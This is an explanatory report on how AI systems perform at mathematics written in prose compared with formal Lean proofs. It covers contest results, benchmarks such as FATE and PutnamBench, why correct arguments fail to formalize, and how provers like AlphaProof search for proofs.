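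*AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026) started a forum discussion in which Joseph Myers called school geometry a useful test of whether a prover can work in fields where Mathlib offers little help. He added that school geometry is still much closer to the core of Mathlib than most advanced mathematics is, so success in it doesn't guarantee success in fields further from that core.

*MechGeo* (2026) describes a system that translates geometry problems into Lean and then proves them. On 43 past IMO problems, the system translated and proved 29 (67%) without help. It proved the other 14 after experts repaired their Lean statements, so translation was the obstacle on this set. The system also solved Problem 2 from IMO 2026 directly from its prose statement.

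Some statements supplied by other people were also wrong. Of 14 geometry statements in an existing Lean benchmark, the system proved 12 and found counterexamples to the other two. Those two left out conditions that rule out degenerate cases, such as a triangle whose three corners lie on one line. Readers of an informal statement assume such conditions automatically.

Combinatorics looks different because prose models had trouble with it too. Axiom notes that both problems Google DeepMind's systems missed in 2024 were combinatorics, as was the one AI systems missed in 2025. The gold-level prose models also missed the 2025 problem, so requiring Lean cannot explain why AI systems failed to solve it.

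AxiomProver's Putnam results suggest that Lean can still add to the difficulty. Two of the four problems it solved late, A5 and B4, were combinatorial. One of Axiom's mathematicians solved B4 with an argument that can be shown in a picture, while AxiomProver worked through many cases. But the system solved A3, a combinatorial game, during the contest. The game's winning strategy is simple enough that the proof doesn't have to follow every possible move. Axiom considers this partly luck and still expects a randomly chosen combinatorics problem to be hard to formalize.

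### How far Lean lagged behind prose

Lean systems have trailed prose systems by at most about two months in the number of problems solved, judging by the dates of reported results. Lean was ahead in 2024, and the best Lean and prose systems were level in July 2025. In July 2026 a system that probably wrote prose got full marks, and by September Leang and colleagues claimed to have solved all six problems in Lean.

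In July 2025 the Lean provers were clearly slower, taking days for work that the prose models did in less than a day of contest time. AxiomProver's eight Putnam problems suggest that this difference had narrowed by December, although the Putnam is a different contest and nobody gave AxiomProver the IMO problems under the same conditions in July. Waiting three days for a proof is a serious handicap in a contest but a small one in research, so the delay might not matter much to a developer unless it also reflects a much larger computing bill.

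Medals make the difference look larger than it was. Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems in 2024 and scored at silver level. NVIDIA's system also solved four in 2026, but two points for incomplete work raised its score from 28 to 30, above the gold threshold of 29. A Lean prover with the same four solutions would have missed gold, because an unfinished Lean proof gets no points.

The contest results can't be used to convert between prose and Lean scores, because no system in the table has separate scores in both formats for the same exam. The companies also chose which systems to enter, how much hardware to use and usually whether to publish the result. A company with a weak Lean prover could publish nothing, so the published scores probably overstate how well AI systems perform in Lean, and the same is true of prose.

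Six problems is also a very small sample. If a system has a 61% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, it solves all six with probability 0.61⁶, or about 5%. So a perfect IMO score doesn't rule out a true success rate as low as 61%, and two systems with perfect scores could still differ by more than 30 percentage points on a longer test. A score of 12 out of 12 doesn't rule out a rate as low as 78%.

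In the discussion of AxiomProver's results, Myers suggested making better use of contest problems by having several systems attempt each one many times independently. Researchers could then count how often each system found each method of solution and measure how long it took. This would still be informative now that the best systems solve every problem at least once, and running the same model in prose and in Lean would show how much the format itself hurts performance.

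## The same problems attempted in prose and in Lean

The contest results compare one company's prose model with another company's Lean prover. Since mid-2025, several research groups have made a more controlled comparison by giving models the same problems in both formats. The models nearly always did far better in prose. But the widest gaps come from tests in which the models had to write whole Lean proofs without running them. Agentic provers, which can run Lean and revise their code, have since solved almost every problem in two of the problem sets.

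### PutnamBench in 2025

An early comparison used PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems with Lean statements. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, general-purpose models wrote prose proofs for 114 of these problems, and judges who had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it graded them. The models received the final answer to any problem that had one, because the Lean statements include it too. Gemini 2.5 Pro got almost 83% of the problems right, while the best formal model, Goedel-Prover-V2, scored under 19% on PutnamBench.

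These figures put prose about 64 points ahead, but they come from two different models, and the Lean score seems to cover all of PutnamBench rather than the 114 problems. Memorised solutions may also have helped the prose model. Prose solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find online, whereas Tsoukalas (2024), one of PutnamBench's creators, wrote on the Lean community's forum that the team planned not to release Lean proofs, so that models would be less likely to have seen them. *The Open Proof Corpus* argues that the gap is too large for memorisation to matter much, which is probably right.

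Its explanation is that models usually needed special training to write Lean, and the general-purpose models that reasoned best struggled to write it. Lean provers therefore couldn't make full use of the best mathematical reasoning available.

*The Open Proof Corpus* warns against comparing Seed-Prover's 50% on PutnamBench with the 83% in prose, because only Seed-Prover worked agentically. Extra computation helps in prose too. On a set of hard contest problems, o4-mini's success rate rose from 26% to 47% when it wrote eight proofs per problem and chose one by comparing them in pairs.

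### Algebra problems in FATE

*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, November 2025) scored the same models in prose and in Lean. Its problems come from abstract and commutative algebra, which study structures such as groups and rings. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of an honours exam or graduate course, and FATE-X has 100 at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam.

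Each model had 64 attempts at a Lean proof of each problem, without seeing any error messages. The models whose reasoning was visible always worked out a prose proof before writing the Lean code. Mathematicians graded this prose for four models, using one attempt per problem:

| Model | FATE-H, prose | FATE-H, Lean | FATE-X, prose | FATE-X, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
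| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

The comparison favored Lean, because a problem counted as solved in Lean if any of the 64 attempts worked. Even so, none of the eight models that Jiang and colleagues tested in Lean scored above 3% on FATE-H or solved any problem on FATE-X.

DeepSeek-R1, the only general-purpose model in the table, had a conversion rate of zero at both levels, although its prose solutions were about as good as those of people in the field. PhD students and postdocs in algebra, given two and a half hours for five problems, solved 73% of the FATE-H problems and 21% of the FATE-X problems they tried.

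On FATE-M, R1 scored 95% in prose and 35% in Lean, a gap of 60 percentage points. The gap grew to 71 points on FATE-H, where R1's Lean score was zero, and shrank to 33 on FATE-X only because its prose score fell. A small gap on very hard problems can just mean that a model fails in both formats.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is translating prose into Lean. The Lean code nearly always followed the model's own prose argument, and it failed mostly because the model cited Mathlib theorems that don't exist or misused Lean.

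Having to write Lean may also have made R1's mathematical reasoning worse. In a separate test on FATE-X, 43% of R1's prose proofs were correct when it saw and wrote only prose. This fell to 39% when it also saw the Lean statement, and to 33% when it had to write a Lean proof as well. Each figure comes from one attempt at each of 100 problems, so some of the 10-point drop could be chance. If the drop is real, having to write Lean can weaken a model's reasoning even before it starts translating.

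Telling R1 to write out the mathematics before the Lean proof didn't help; it scored 32%. A developer might avoid the loss by having one model finish the proof in prose and another translate it into Lean. Jiang and colleagues suggest developing the two abilities separately.

### Analysis problems in MA-ProofBench

Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-ProofBench*, tested newer models on 200 theorems from analysis, the study of limits, continuity and integration. Half are at undergraduate level and half are at the level of a PhD qualifying exam. Three open models wrote one prose proof of each theorem, and GPT-5.5 graded the proofs. The same models also had 32 attempts per theorem in Lean, again without feedback. The table shows how many of the 100 theorems at each level they proved:

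| Model | Undergraduate, prose | Undergraduate, Lean | PhD level, prose | PhD level, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

Grader error can't explain gaps this large. Even if GPT-5.5 accepted 27% of the wrong proofs, as it did on Kong and colleagues' deliberately difficult set, GLM-5.1's prose scores would fall only to about 86 and 66.

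The table also shows that skill in prose doesn't fully determine skill in Lean. GLM-5.1 wrote more correct prose proofs than DeepSeek-V3.2 but almost no working Lean. Counting the theorems each model proved understates the difference. Each model made 3,200 attempts at the undergraduate theorems, and their average success rates imply that about 67 of DeepSeek's attempts and about 2 of GLM's worked.

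Training on Lean is a likely reason some models do better. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-3-Nano on a large collection of Lean proofs. The model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, but it proved four undergraduate theorems in Lean, while the much larger GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-235B proved one each. Pu and colleagues also mention familiarity with Mathlib and the ability to finish the remaining goals in a proof as possible reasons.

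Lean training didn't help much on the harder, PhD-level half of the problems. The specialised DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved nine undergraduate theorems, the most of any open model, but only one at PhD level, where the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3.2 proved two. These numbers are too small to rank the two models, but the prover had clearly lost its advantage. However good its mathematics is, a model must write good Lean to get more than a few proofs accepted, but it also has to find the argument.

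Commercial models did best in Lean. With eight attempts per theorem, GPT-5.5 proved 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the PhD-level ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 13% and 5%. Pu and colleagues didn't test either model in prose, so the gaps between their prose and Lean results are unknown, but they are probably large too, since GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be much worse than GLM-5.1 at writing prose proofs.

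### Partial marks and final answers

*QuantumLean-Bench*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, pairs prose and Lean versions of 932 problems from quantum physics, chemistry, computing and related fields. Each answer gets 0, 1 or 2 marks. GPT-5.4 got full marks on 96.1% of the problems in prose and 36.1% in Lean, a gap of 60 percentage points.

GPT-5.4's average marks were closer, at 98.1% of the maximum in prose and 62.1% in Lean. If both Lean figures cover the same problems, about 52% of its Lean answers received one mark and only about 12% received none, so most of the failures were partly right. A partly right Lean answer is no use to someone who needs an accepted proof, but an agentic prover may be able to repair it.

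*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 fields of university mathematics. It compares Lean proofs with two kinds of question that don't require a proof. Direct-answer questions ask for a result, such as the expected length of a random walk, and multiple-choice questions ask which theorem or method would be most useful for a problem.

| Model | Lean proof | Direct answer | Multiple choice |
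|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.9% | 58.0% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6% | 4.9% | 21.2% |

These figures don't measure the gap between formal and informal reasoning, because they include no prose proofs and only some of the problems could be turned into direct-answer questions. The Lean scores may also be slightly low, because they appear to be percentages of 320 problems, only 298 of which have Lean statements.

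The last row still helps explain why some models do so much worse in Lean than in prose. Goedel-Prover-SFT, an early version of the specialised prover, matched GPT-5.4's score in Lean but could hardly answer the direct questions. It had learned to write certain kinds of Lean proof without learning to solve mathematics problems more generally, whereas GPT-5.4 could solve problems but was weak at writing Lean proofs.

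Yuan and colleagues then added the correct multiple-choice answer to the Lean prompt as a hint. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 proved more theorems with the hint, while two early Goedel provers proved far fewer. So a developer can't assume that adding good advice in prose will improve a specialised prover. Liu and colleagues' system, which first found an answer in prose, may have worked better because it put the answer into the Lean statement, the usual form of input for its prover.

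### When the model can run Lean

Most of the Lean scores above come from models that got no feedback on whether their code worked, and a developer would have no reason to use a model this way. *LEAP* (2026) shows how misleading such scores can be. On the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved none in 128 attempts per problem, and Goedel-Prover-V2 also proved none. The agentic prover that *LEAP* introduces proved all 12. Axiom's system and another agentic prover, Numina-Lean-Agent, had already done so.

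The same pattern appears in computational and applied mathematics. *CAM-Bench* (2026) gave two agentic provers, Aristotle and M2F, up to eight hours for each of 200 problems. Both did substantially better than models that wrote proofs directly, and better than simpler agents.

Access to Lean doesn't always help this much. Yuan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could search Mathlib and revise its code. Codex proved 21 theorems that GPT-5.4 had failed to prove alone. GPT-5.4 had proved about 34 by itself, so together they proved about 55, less than a fifth of the benchmark.

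Most of the proofs the agents found were short, and only seven of Codex's proofs chained three or more intermediate results. Codex seems to have helped mainly when GPT-5.4 already had the right idea and needed a suitable Mathlib theorem or a simpler way to express the argument. No system in the domain comparison, including Codex, proved anything in topology.

*LEAP*'s prover took 822 minutes for its 12 problems, an average of more than an hour each. Its longer runs may explain some of its advantage over Codex, though the two also worked on different problems.

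The software connecting a model to Lean can matter as much as the model. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 tasks about software correctness. At the same low reasoning-effort setting, the model solved 70 tasks through one coding tool and all 100 through another.

Results on FATE changed quickly once researchers used agentic provers. Three months after Jiang and colleagues' paper, *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) and *M2F* (2026) reported much higher Lean scores on the same problems:

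| Test | FATE-M | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 in prose, one attempt | 95% | 71% | 33% |
| Best Lean score without feedback, 64 attempts | 63% | 3% | 0% |
| *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, in Lean | 98% | 66% | 24% |
| *M2F*, in Lean | Not reported here | 96% | Not reported here |

The minimal agent could use up to about 3 million tokens on each of the harder problems. M2F, which was built to formalize mathematical literature, proved 96 of the FATE-H problems automatically and another with light help from an expert. Two went unsolved, and the remaining problem had a mistake in its Lean statement.

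The gap on FATE-H has therefore almost closed for the best systems. R1 is now an old model, and a newer one given several attempts might well solve nearly every problem in prose. But M2F scored 96%, so no prose model could beat it by more than four percentage points.

The result is different on FATE-X. The minimal agent's 24% is slightly above the 21% that algebra researchers managed under time pressure, but below R1's 33% and further below the 43% that R1 reached when it only had to write prose. One reason may be gaps in Mathlib's coverage. Jiang and colleagues had to write new definitions for 38% of the FATE-X problems, so a prover can't rely on Mathlib for theorems about every concept in those problems.

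### PutnamBench in 2026

PutnamBench went from almost entirely unsolved to completely solved in about two years. In July 2024, Tsoukalas reported that the methods his team tested had together solved one of its 640 Lean problems. By December 2025, the leader was Aleph Prover, a system designed to verify software, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025), a page its developer has kept updating.

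| Date | Best reported Lean result |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 1 of 640 |
| 2025, Seed-Prover | About 50% |
| December 2025, before Aleph's new result | 462 of 660 |
| 22 December 2025, Aleph | 637 of 672 |
| 6 January 2026, Aleph | 668 of 672 |
| 25 August 2026, Aleph | 672 of 672 |

For the final result, Logical Intelligence started with a limit of $100 per problem and raised it in stages for the problems Aleph hadn't solved. Aleph's average cost was about $74 per problem. The company submitted the results to PutnamBench's creators for verification.

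No prose score can exceed a perfect Lean score, so Aleph's gap on these problems is zero or less. Its conversion rate must also be 100%, provided it can solve at least some of the problems in prose. The 64-point lead that prose had in 2025 has disappeared, even if current prose systems would also solve every problem.

PutnamBench supplies the final answers, so Aleph's 672 proofs are an Easy Mode result. The Lean systems that Liu and colleagues compared in Hard Mode stayed below 10%. Aleph is far stronger than those systems and would surely do better, but its Easy Mode result doesn't show how much better.

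Memorized prose solutions may have helped here too, since a system that has memorized a solution only has to translate it into Lean. The 2025 Putnam is better evidence that systems can find new proofs, because AxiomProver began working on the problems during the contest.

Some of PutnamBench's Lean statements were wrong, too. While working on the proofs, Aleph found 28 that didn't match the English problems. People checked its corrections, and PutnamBench's creators accepted all of them. Provers had therefore been given the wrong problem in about 4% of the benchmark. If any of those statements were false, no prover could have reached 100% before the corrections, and errors in the benchmark caused some earlier failures in Lean.

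## Why a correct prose argument fails to become a Lean proof

The models that scored near zero in Lean on FATE had often found a correct prose proof first. What they couldn't do was write it in Lean. Even a very short argument has several places where this can go wrong:

> Among any three whole numbers, there are two whose average is also a whole number. Two of the three must be both even or both odd. Without loss of generality, let them be a and b. Then a + b is clearly even, so (a + b)/2 is a whole number.

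### Definitions and types

A Lean author first has to decide what "whole number" means. Lean has a type ℕ for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a type ℤ that also includes the negative integers. The argument works for both, so suppose the author picks ℤ.

When Lean divides one integer by another, it rounds the result to an integer, so (1 + 2)/2 is 1. A theorem stating that the average (a + b)/2 is an integer would therefore be trivially true for any integers a and b.

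The author could use rational numbers instead, where (1 + 2)/2 is 3/2. But in Lean the integer 3 and the rational number 3 are different objects, so the author needs a coercion to convert one into the other, and then has to transfer every fact about a and b to their rational versions. Mathematicians treat the two 3s as the same without comment. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), which presents a proof by AxiomProver, lists such "informal identifications" among the shortcuts that human readers allow but Lean doesn't.

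The simplest solution is to avoid division and state that a + b is even.

### "Clearly" and "without loss of generality"

Here is a direct proof of that version:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem two_of_three (a b c : ℤ) :
    Even (a + b) ∨ Even (b + c) ∨ Even (a + c) := by
  rcases Int.even_or_odd a with ha | ha
  · rcases Int.even_or_odd b with hb | hb
    · exact Or.inl (ha.add hb)
    · rcases Int.even_or_odd c with hc | hc
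      · exact Or.inr (Or.inr (ha.add hc))
      · exact Or.inr (Or.inl (hb.add_odd hc))
  · rcases Int.even_or_odd b with hb | hb
    · rcases Int.even_or_odd c with hc | hc
      · exact Or.inr (Or.inl (hb.add hc))
      · exact Or.inr (Or.inr (ha.add_odd hc))
    · exact Or.inl (ha.add_odd hb)
```

The `rcases` lines split the proof into cases, depending on whether each number is even or odd. The prose argument covers one pair and leaves the reader to see that the others work the same way. The Lean proof covers six cases, using `Or.inl` and `Or.inr` in each to specify which of the three sums is even. It replaces "clearly" with two Mathlib theorems, one for adding even numbers and one for adding odd numbers. Mathlib has a `wlog` tactic for "without loss of generality", but the author still has to prove that the other cases follow from the chosen one.

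Someone who knows Lean well could replace all eleven lines of the proof with two:

```lean
  simp only [Int.even_iff]
  omega
```

The first line restates "even" as "leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2". The `omega` tactic then proves simple facts about whole-number arithmetic. Most steps in advanced mathematics have no such tactic.

*FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from machine learning theory, a proof that a step of gradient descent lowers a function by at least a certain amount. The prose proof is a short chain of equations and inequalities. Copied into Lean, the chain has four steps, and each still needs its own proof. Yang and colleagues extracted 4,937 small steps like these from existing Lean projects. The original author needed only one line of Lean in 3,924 cases, but a prover has to find that line, and the provers tested did much worse on steps that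 took the original author several lines.

### Names and versions

A Lean proof must cite a Mathlib theorem by its exact name. Klingner and colleagues collected failed proofs, some of which cited `Padic.valuation_nonneg`, which sounds like a Mathlib theorem but doesn't exist.

Looking up documentation helps models write valid Lean. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.1 to restate textbook exercises using Mathlib's definitions. About 60% of its attempts were valid Lean, rising to about 90% when it could search the web for documentation.

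Even a correct name can stop working, because Lean and Mathlib keep changing. Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProofBridge* that new versions of Lean don't always accept code written for old ones. They prepared a copy of the miniF2F benchmark for Lean 4.15 so that all their data used one version, while the AxiomProver proof above used Lean 4.26. A model trained on older code can therefore write a proof that an earlier version of Lean would have accepted but the current one rejects.

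### Theory missing from Mathlib

Everything in the three-number example is already in Mathlib. When a proof relies on theory that isn't, someone has to formalize that theory first. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes how the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024 by temporarily assuming the mathematics known by about the 1980s. Claude's full version contained 13.4 million lines and 29,500 intermediate lemmas, according to *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026).

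*Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* finds that recent AI-written proofs in information theory mostly don't add to the shared theory that should make later projects easier. Other projects can't easily reuse these proofs, so models tend to start from scratch and write another long proof.

### The de Bruijn factor

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the prose original. N. G. de Bruijn, who developed the early proof language Automath, observed that formal versions might be 10 or 20 times longer, but that the ratio stayed constant as he formalized more of a book.

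The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk measured how much longer a formal text is than its informal original by dividing the size of the formal file by the size of the informal one. He compressed both files first to reduce the effect of long variable names and blank spaces. *The De Bruijn Factor* reports ratios of 3.7 for an Automath version of a textbook on the foundations of arithmetic, and 3.1 and 4.1 for two texts in another system, Mizar. The longer list on his web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* runs from 0.44 for a page of number theory to 8.8 for a page of topology, with most values near four. Wiedijk suspects that the factor stays around four because people choose texts their software can handle, so harder texts could well have higher factors.

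*A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports a formal proof slightly shorter than the original, even though 53 of its 240 lines prove things the original left out. The paper attributes this to an existing library for the subject and Isabelle's strong automation. It says that a formal proof is more typically 4 times as long as the original, and that 10 times is not unusual.

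AI-written Lean proofs can be much longer than existing Lean proofs of the same results. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) compared the lengths of the two, using successful proofs from small specialised provers. The median AI proof was 7.8 times as long as the existing one for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 16 times as long for Goedel-Prover-V2. The AI proofs would be longer still relative to prose proofs. On the hardest results that DeepSeek's prover proved, however, its proofs were about as long as the existing ones. Much of the excess seems to come from easy results, where an experienced author would know a short proof.

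### The errors Lean reports

Klingner and colleagues sorted about 56,000 failed attempts by what went wrong. The attempts were on miniF2F, which contains contest-style problems, and miniCTX, which supplies new definitions with its theorems.

| Reason for failure | miniF2F | miniCTX |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Lean syntax | 8.0% | 18.7% |
| A tactic didn't work | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| Part of the proof was missing | 18.1% | 9.8% |
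| No usable proof, such as a `sorry` or an empty response | 16.4% | 10.2% |
| An expression had the wrong type | 11.4% | 9.1% |
| A name didn't exist | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| Lean couldn't fill in details left implicit | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| An arithmetic tactic failed | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| The proof continued after it was finished | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| Lean ran out of time | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Other | 4.2% | 5.6% |

These categories describe how a proof failed, but not why. A part could be missing because the model's approach was wrong, or because the approach was right but the model couldn't find the theorem it needed. Outdated code would probably show up as a missing name or a failed tactic. So we can't tell from the table what share of the failures began with correct mathematics.

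Invalid syntax, missing names and details Lean couldn't fill in make up 16% of the failures on miniF2F but 38% on miniCTX. Unfamiliar definitions seem to make it harder to write valid Lean, apart from the difficulty of the mathematics.

Error messages have had mixed results in helping models fix such mistakes. On miniF2F, models scored 7.7 points higher on average when they used the messages to revise one proof than when they made separate attempts. On miniCTX, they scored 1.4 points lower on average, although Claude Opus 4.7 gained 22 points and Qwen 3.5 lost 22.

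Klingner and colleagues suspect that smaller models lose track of earlier errors because Lean's messages are long. This doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can read very long inputs, also lost 8 points. Revising can also keep a model working on a bad plan when a fresh attempt might find a better one. But each model went through the revision process only once, so a second run might give different results.

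### Finding an argument and expressing it

*Live Lean Triathlon*, a benchmark by Cao, Qiu and colleagues, varies how much of the mathematics a model receives. It has 110 theorems, most of them from Wikipedia, and agentic provers were tested on 20 of them. In all three modes, the prover gets the theorem statement in Lean. In the first, it gets nothing else. In the second, it also gets a sketch, which is a list of intermediate lemmas stated in Lean but not proved. In the third, it gets a blueprint, which is a detailed prose proof that an expert has checked.

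| Help given | Theorems Claude Opus 4.7 proved |
|---|---|
| None | 8 of 20 |
| Sketch in Lean | 14 of 20 |
| Blueprint in prose | 14 of 20 |

The blueprint mode comes close to measuring a conversion rate, except that people wrote the prose proofs. Given these proofs, Claude still failed to produce a Lean proof for six of the 20 theorems. It failed on 12 without help, so finding the argument was also a problem. Claude got the same score with the sketch as with the blueprint, but faster and at lower cost, presumably because the sketch already had the main steps in Lean.

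DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude when it had a sketch or a blueprint. Without either, it worked much longer and proved more theorems than Claude had with a sketch. Cao and colleagues conclude that Claude gives up early, so its score of eight may reflect its persistence more than its ability to find arguments. Even in the unaided mode, the standard instructions told the provers that they could ask Gemini for advice and use a separate tool to write prose proofs.

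TheoremBench tested a similar kind of help on much smaller models. Pham and colleagues added earlier results to classical theorems as assumptions the prover could use. With 64 attempts per theorem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score rose from 5% to 26%, and Goedel-Prover-V2's rose from 5% to 12%. An older Goedel prover didn't improve at all, so a prover can have the right intermediate results and still be unable to use them.

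A full research paper is a harder test. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that takes a paper's source file and the statements to prove. The system formalized results from two recent papers in Lean developments of 3,988 to 14,592 lines. Aristotle, which solved five IMO problems in 2025, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

### Unfamiliar names and definitions

Models have seen a great deal of Mathlib in training, so they might rely more on familiar names than on logic. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tested this with the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds arithmetic from basic axioms. Li scrambled the game's names to different degrees, so that `add` could become a random string, but left the logic unchanged. Five models tried the 68 problems in each version.

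Scrambling the names significantly affected the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It made no significant difference for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, though GPT-5's result was close enough to the significance threshold that a small effect is possible. All five models took longer, but the stronger reasoners could evidently do without familiar names.

Changing the definitions lowered scores more. TaoBench takes 150 exercises from the Lean companion to Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many concepts from scratch, and pairs each with an equivalent statement that uses Mathlib's definitions. Specialised provers, with 128 attempts per problem, scored an average of 26 percentage points lower with Tao's definitions than with Mathlib's. The best of them fell from 73% to 49%. Three general-purpose models, with eight attempts per problem, scored about 17 points lower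 on average.

Some of the drop that Taylor and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar definitions probably comes from the models having to prove basic facts that Mathlib would have supplied. A Mathlib definition comes with many proved theorems about it, while the models received only the parts of Tao's text that Lean needed to compile each exercise.

### Why fields differ

Having the right definitions in Mathlib makes a theorem easy to state but not necessarily easy to prove. In number theory and combinatorics, Cao and colleagues could easily write the statements but often had no complete Lean proof. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate how much of the material needed for each of the 20 test theorems was already in Mathlib. It estimated 85% for a theorem in commutative algebra, but less than 50% for each of the five in number theory.

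In TheoremBench, by contrast, number theory was one of the provers' stronger fields, along with algebra, analysis and logic. The likely reason is that Pham and colleagues started from theorems that people had already proved in Lean, while Cao and colleagues looked for theorems that nobody had. Probability and measure theory were hard for every prover in TheoremBench.

*Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) reports that an author can't put an argument based on geometric intuition into Lean directly and first has to spell it out on paper. In physics, someone has to formalize the basic concepts before anyone can state a theorem. In game theory, Cao and colleagues found that published theorems were often too imprecise to have a single formal meaning, so whoever formalizes one has to decide what it claims before trying to prove it.

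## How Lean provers search for proofs

A model that makes only one attempt at a Lean proof of a hard theorem will usually fail. Successful provers make many attempts and use Lean's response to each one to decide what to try next. They differ in how much the model writes before Lean checks it, which can be a single tactic, a whole proof, or a plan that reduces the theorem to smaller lemmas. They also differ in how much of the mathematics the model works out in prose before writing any Lean.

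### One tactic at a time

AlphaProof builds a proof tactic by tactic. Its neural network reads the current proof state, suggests several tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Lean then runs each suggested tactic. AlphaProof discards the tactics that fail, and each one that works produces a new proof state, for which the network can suggest more tactics.

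These states form a tree that soon becomes too large to explore fully. AlphaProof therefore scores the tactics at each state and follows the one with the highest score. Apart from an adjustment to the prior, the score is:

score = Q + c × prior × √N / (n + 1)

Q rises as the estimated number of remaining steps falls. The prior is the probability the network assigned to the tactic. N is the number of times the search has followed any tactic from this state, n is the number of times it has followed this one, and c sets the weight given to exploration.

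Suppose the search has followed `simp` 24 times and `induction` once, and the network gave them priors of 60% and 10%. N is 25, so the exploration part of the score is c × 0.6 × 5 / 25 = 0.12c for `simp` and c × 0.1 × 5 / 2 = 0.25c for `induction`. The search will try `induction` next unless the Q for `simp` is more than 0.13c higher.

Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need proofs. AlphaProof then favours the subgoal that looks hardest. This makes sense because proofs of the easy subgoals are useless if the hard one cannot be proved.

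After general training on code and mathematics, the network learned to imitate about 300,000 tactics from human proofs in Mathlib. It then improved by reinforcement learning, attempting problems and training on the attempts that succeeded. This required far more Lean problems than people had written, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million prose problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.

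Many of the translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 IMO, the translator got 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems right on its first try. But a mistranslated statement is still useful for training, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it and Lean can check either result. Accurate translation matters much less in training than when a user wants an answer to a particular question.

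Mistranslation may still have mattered in combinatorics, where the translator got only a third of the sampled problems right. This could have left AlphaProof with few correctly translated combinatorics problems to learn from. Even with its largest compute budget, it solved 20% of past IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with over 70% in algebra and in number theory.

AlphaProof can also keep training on a single hard problem. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants of it, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and the network trains on these alongside the original. The table compares this test-time training with search alone. A TPU is Google's AI chip. The IMO set excludes geometry problems.

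| Method | Average computing per problem | 258 past IMO problems | 189 Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search alone | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues say test-time training is crucial for the hardest problems, but the bottom row also uses a thousand times as much computing as the 12-hour search. On the IMO problems, each tenfold increase in computing added about four points with search alone and about five with test-time training. Without a score for search alone at 500 TPU days, it's hard to say how much the variants contributed.

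During its search, AlphaProof's network goes straight from a proof state to a tactic, without writing a prose argument. But at the 2024 IMO, it worked with a general-purpose model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which proposed 500 candidates for each problem that asked for an answer. AlphaProof first tried to disprove the candidates. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6. It then tried to prove the remaining candidates.

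### Whole proofs and revisions

A whole-proof prover receives a Lean statement and writes a complete proof before Lean checks any of it. If Lean rejects the proof, the simplest response is to discard it and generate another. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of specialised provers that work this way. The largest solved 93% of miniF2F but only 93 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. Aleph, an agentic prover, had already solved 668 of them.

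Goedel-Prover-V2 can also revise a rejected proof using Lean's error messages. Seed-Prover also organizes its proofs as a series of lemmas. According to Liu, Yin and colleagues, each new attempt draws on Lean's feedback, the lemmas already proved and the model's own summary of its work. If a mistake occurs near the end of a long proof, the lemmas proved before it can still be used. ByteDance trained Seed-Prover 1.5 with reinforcement learning to call Lean and related tools repeatedly as it works.

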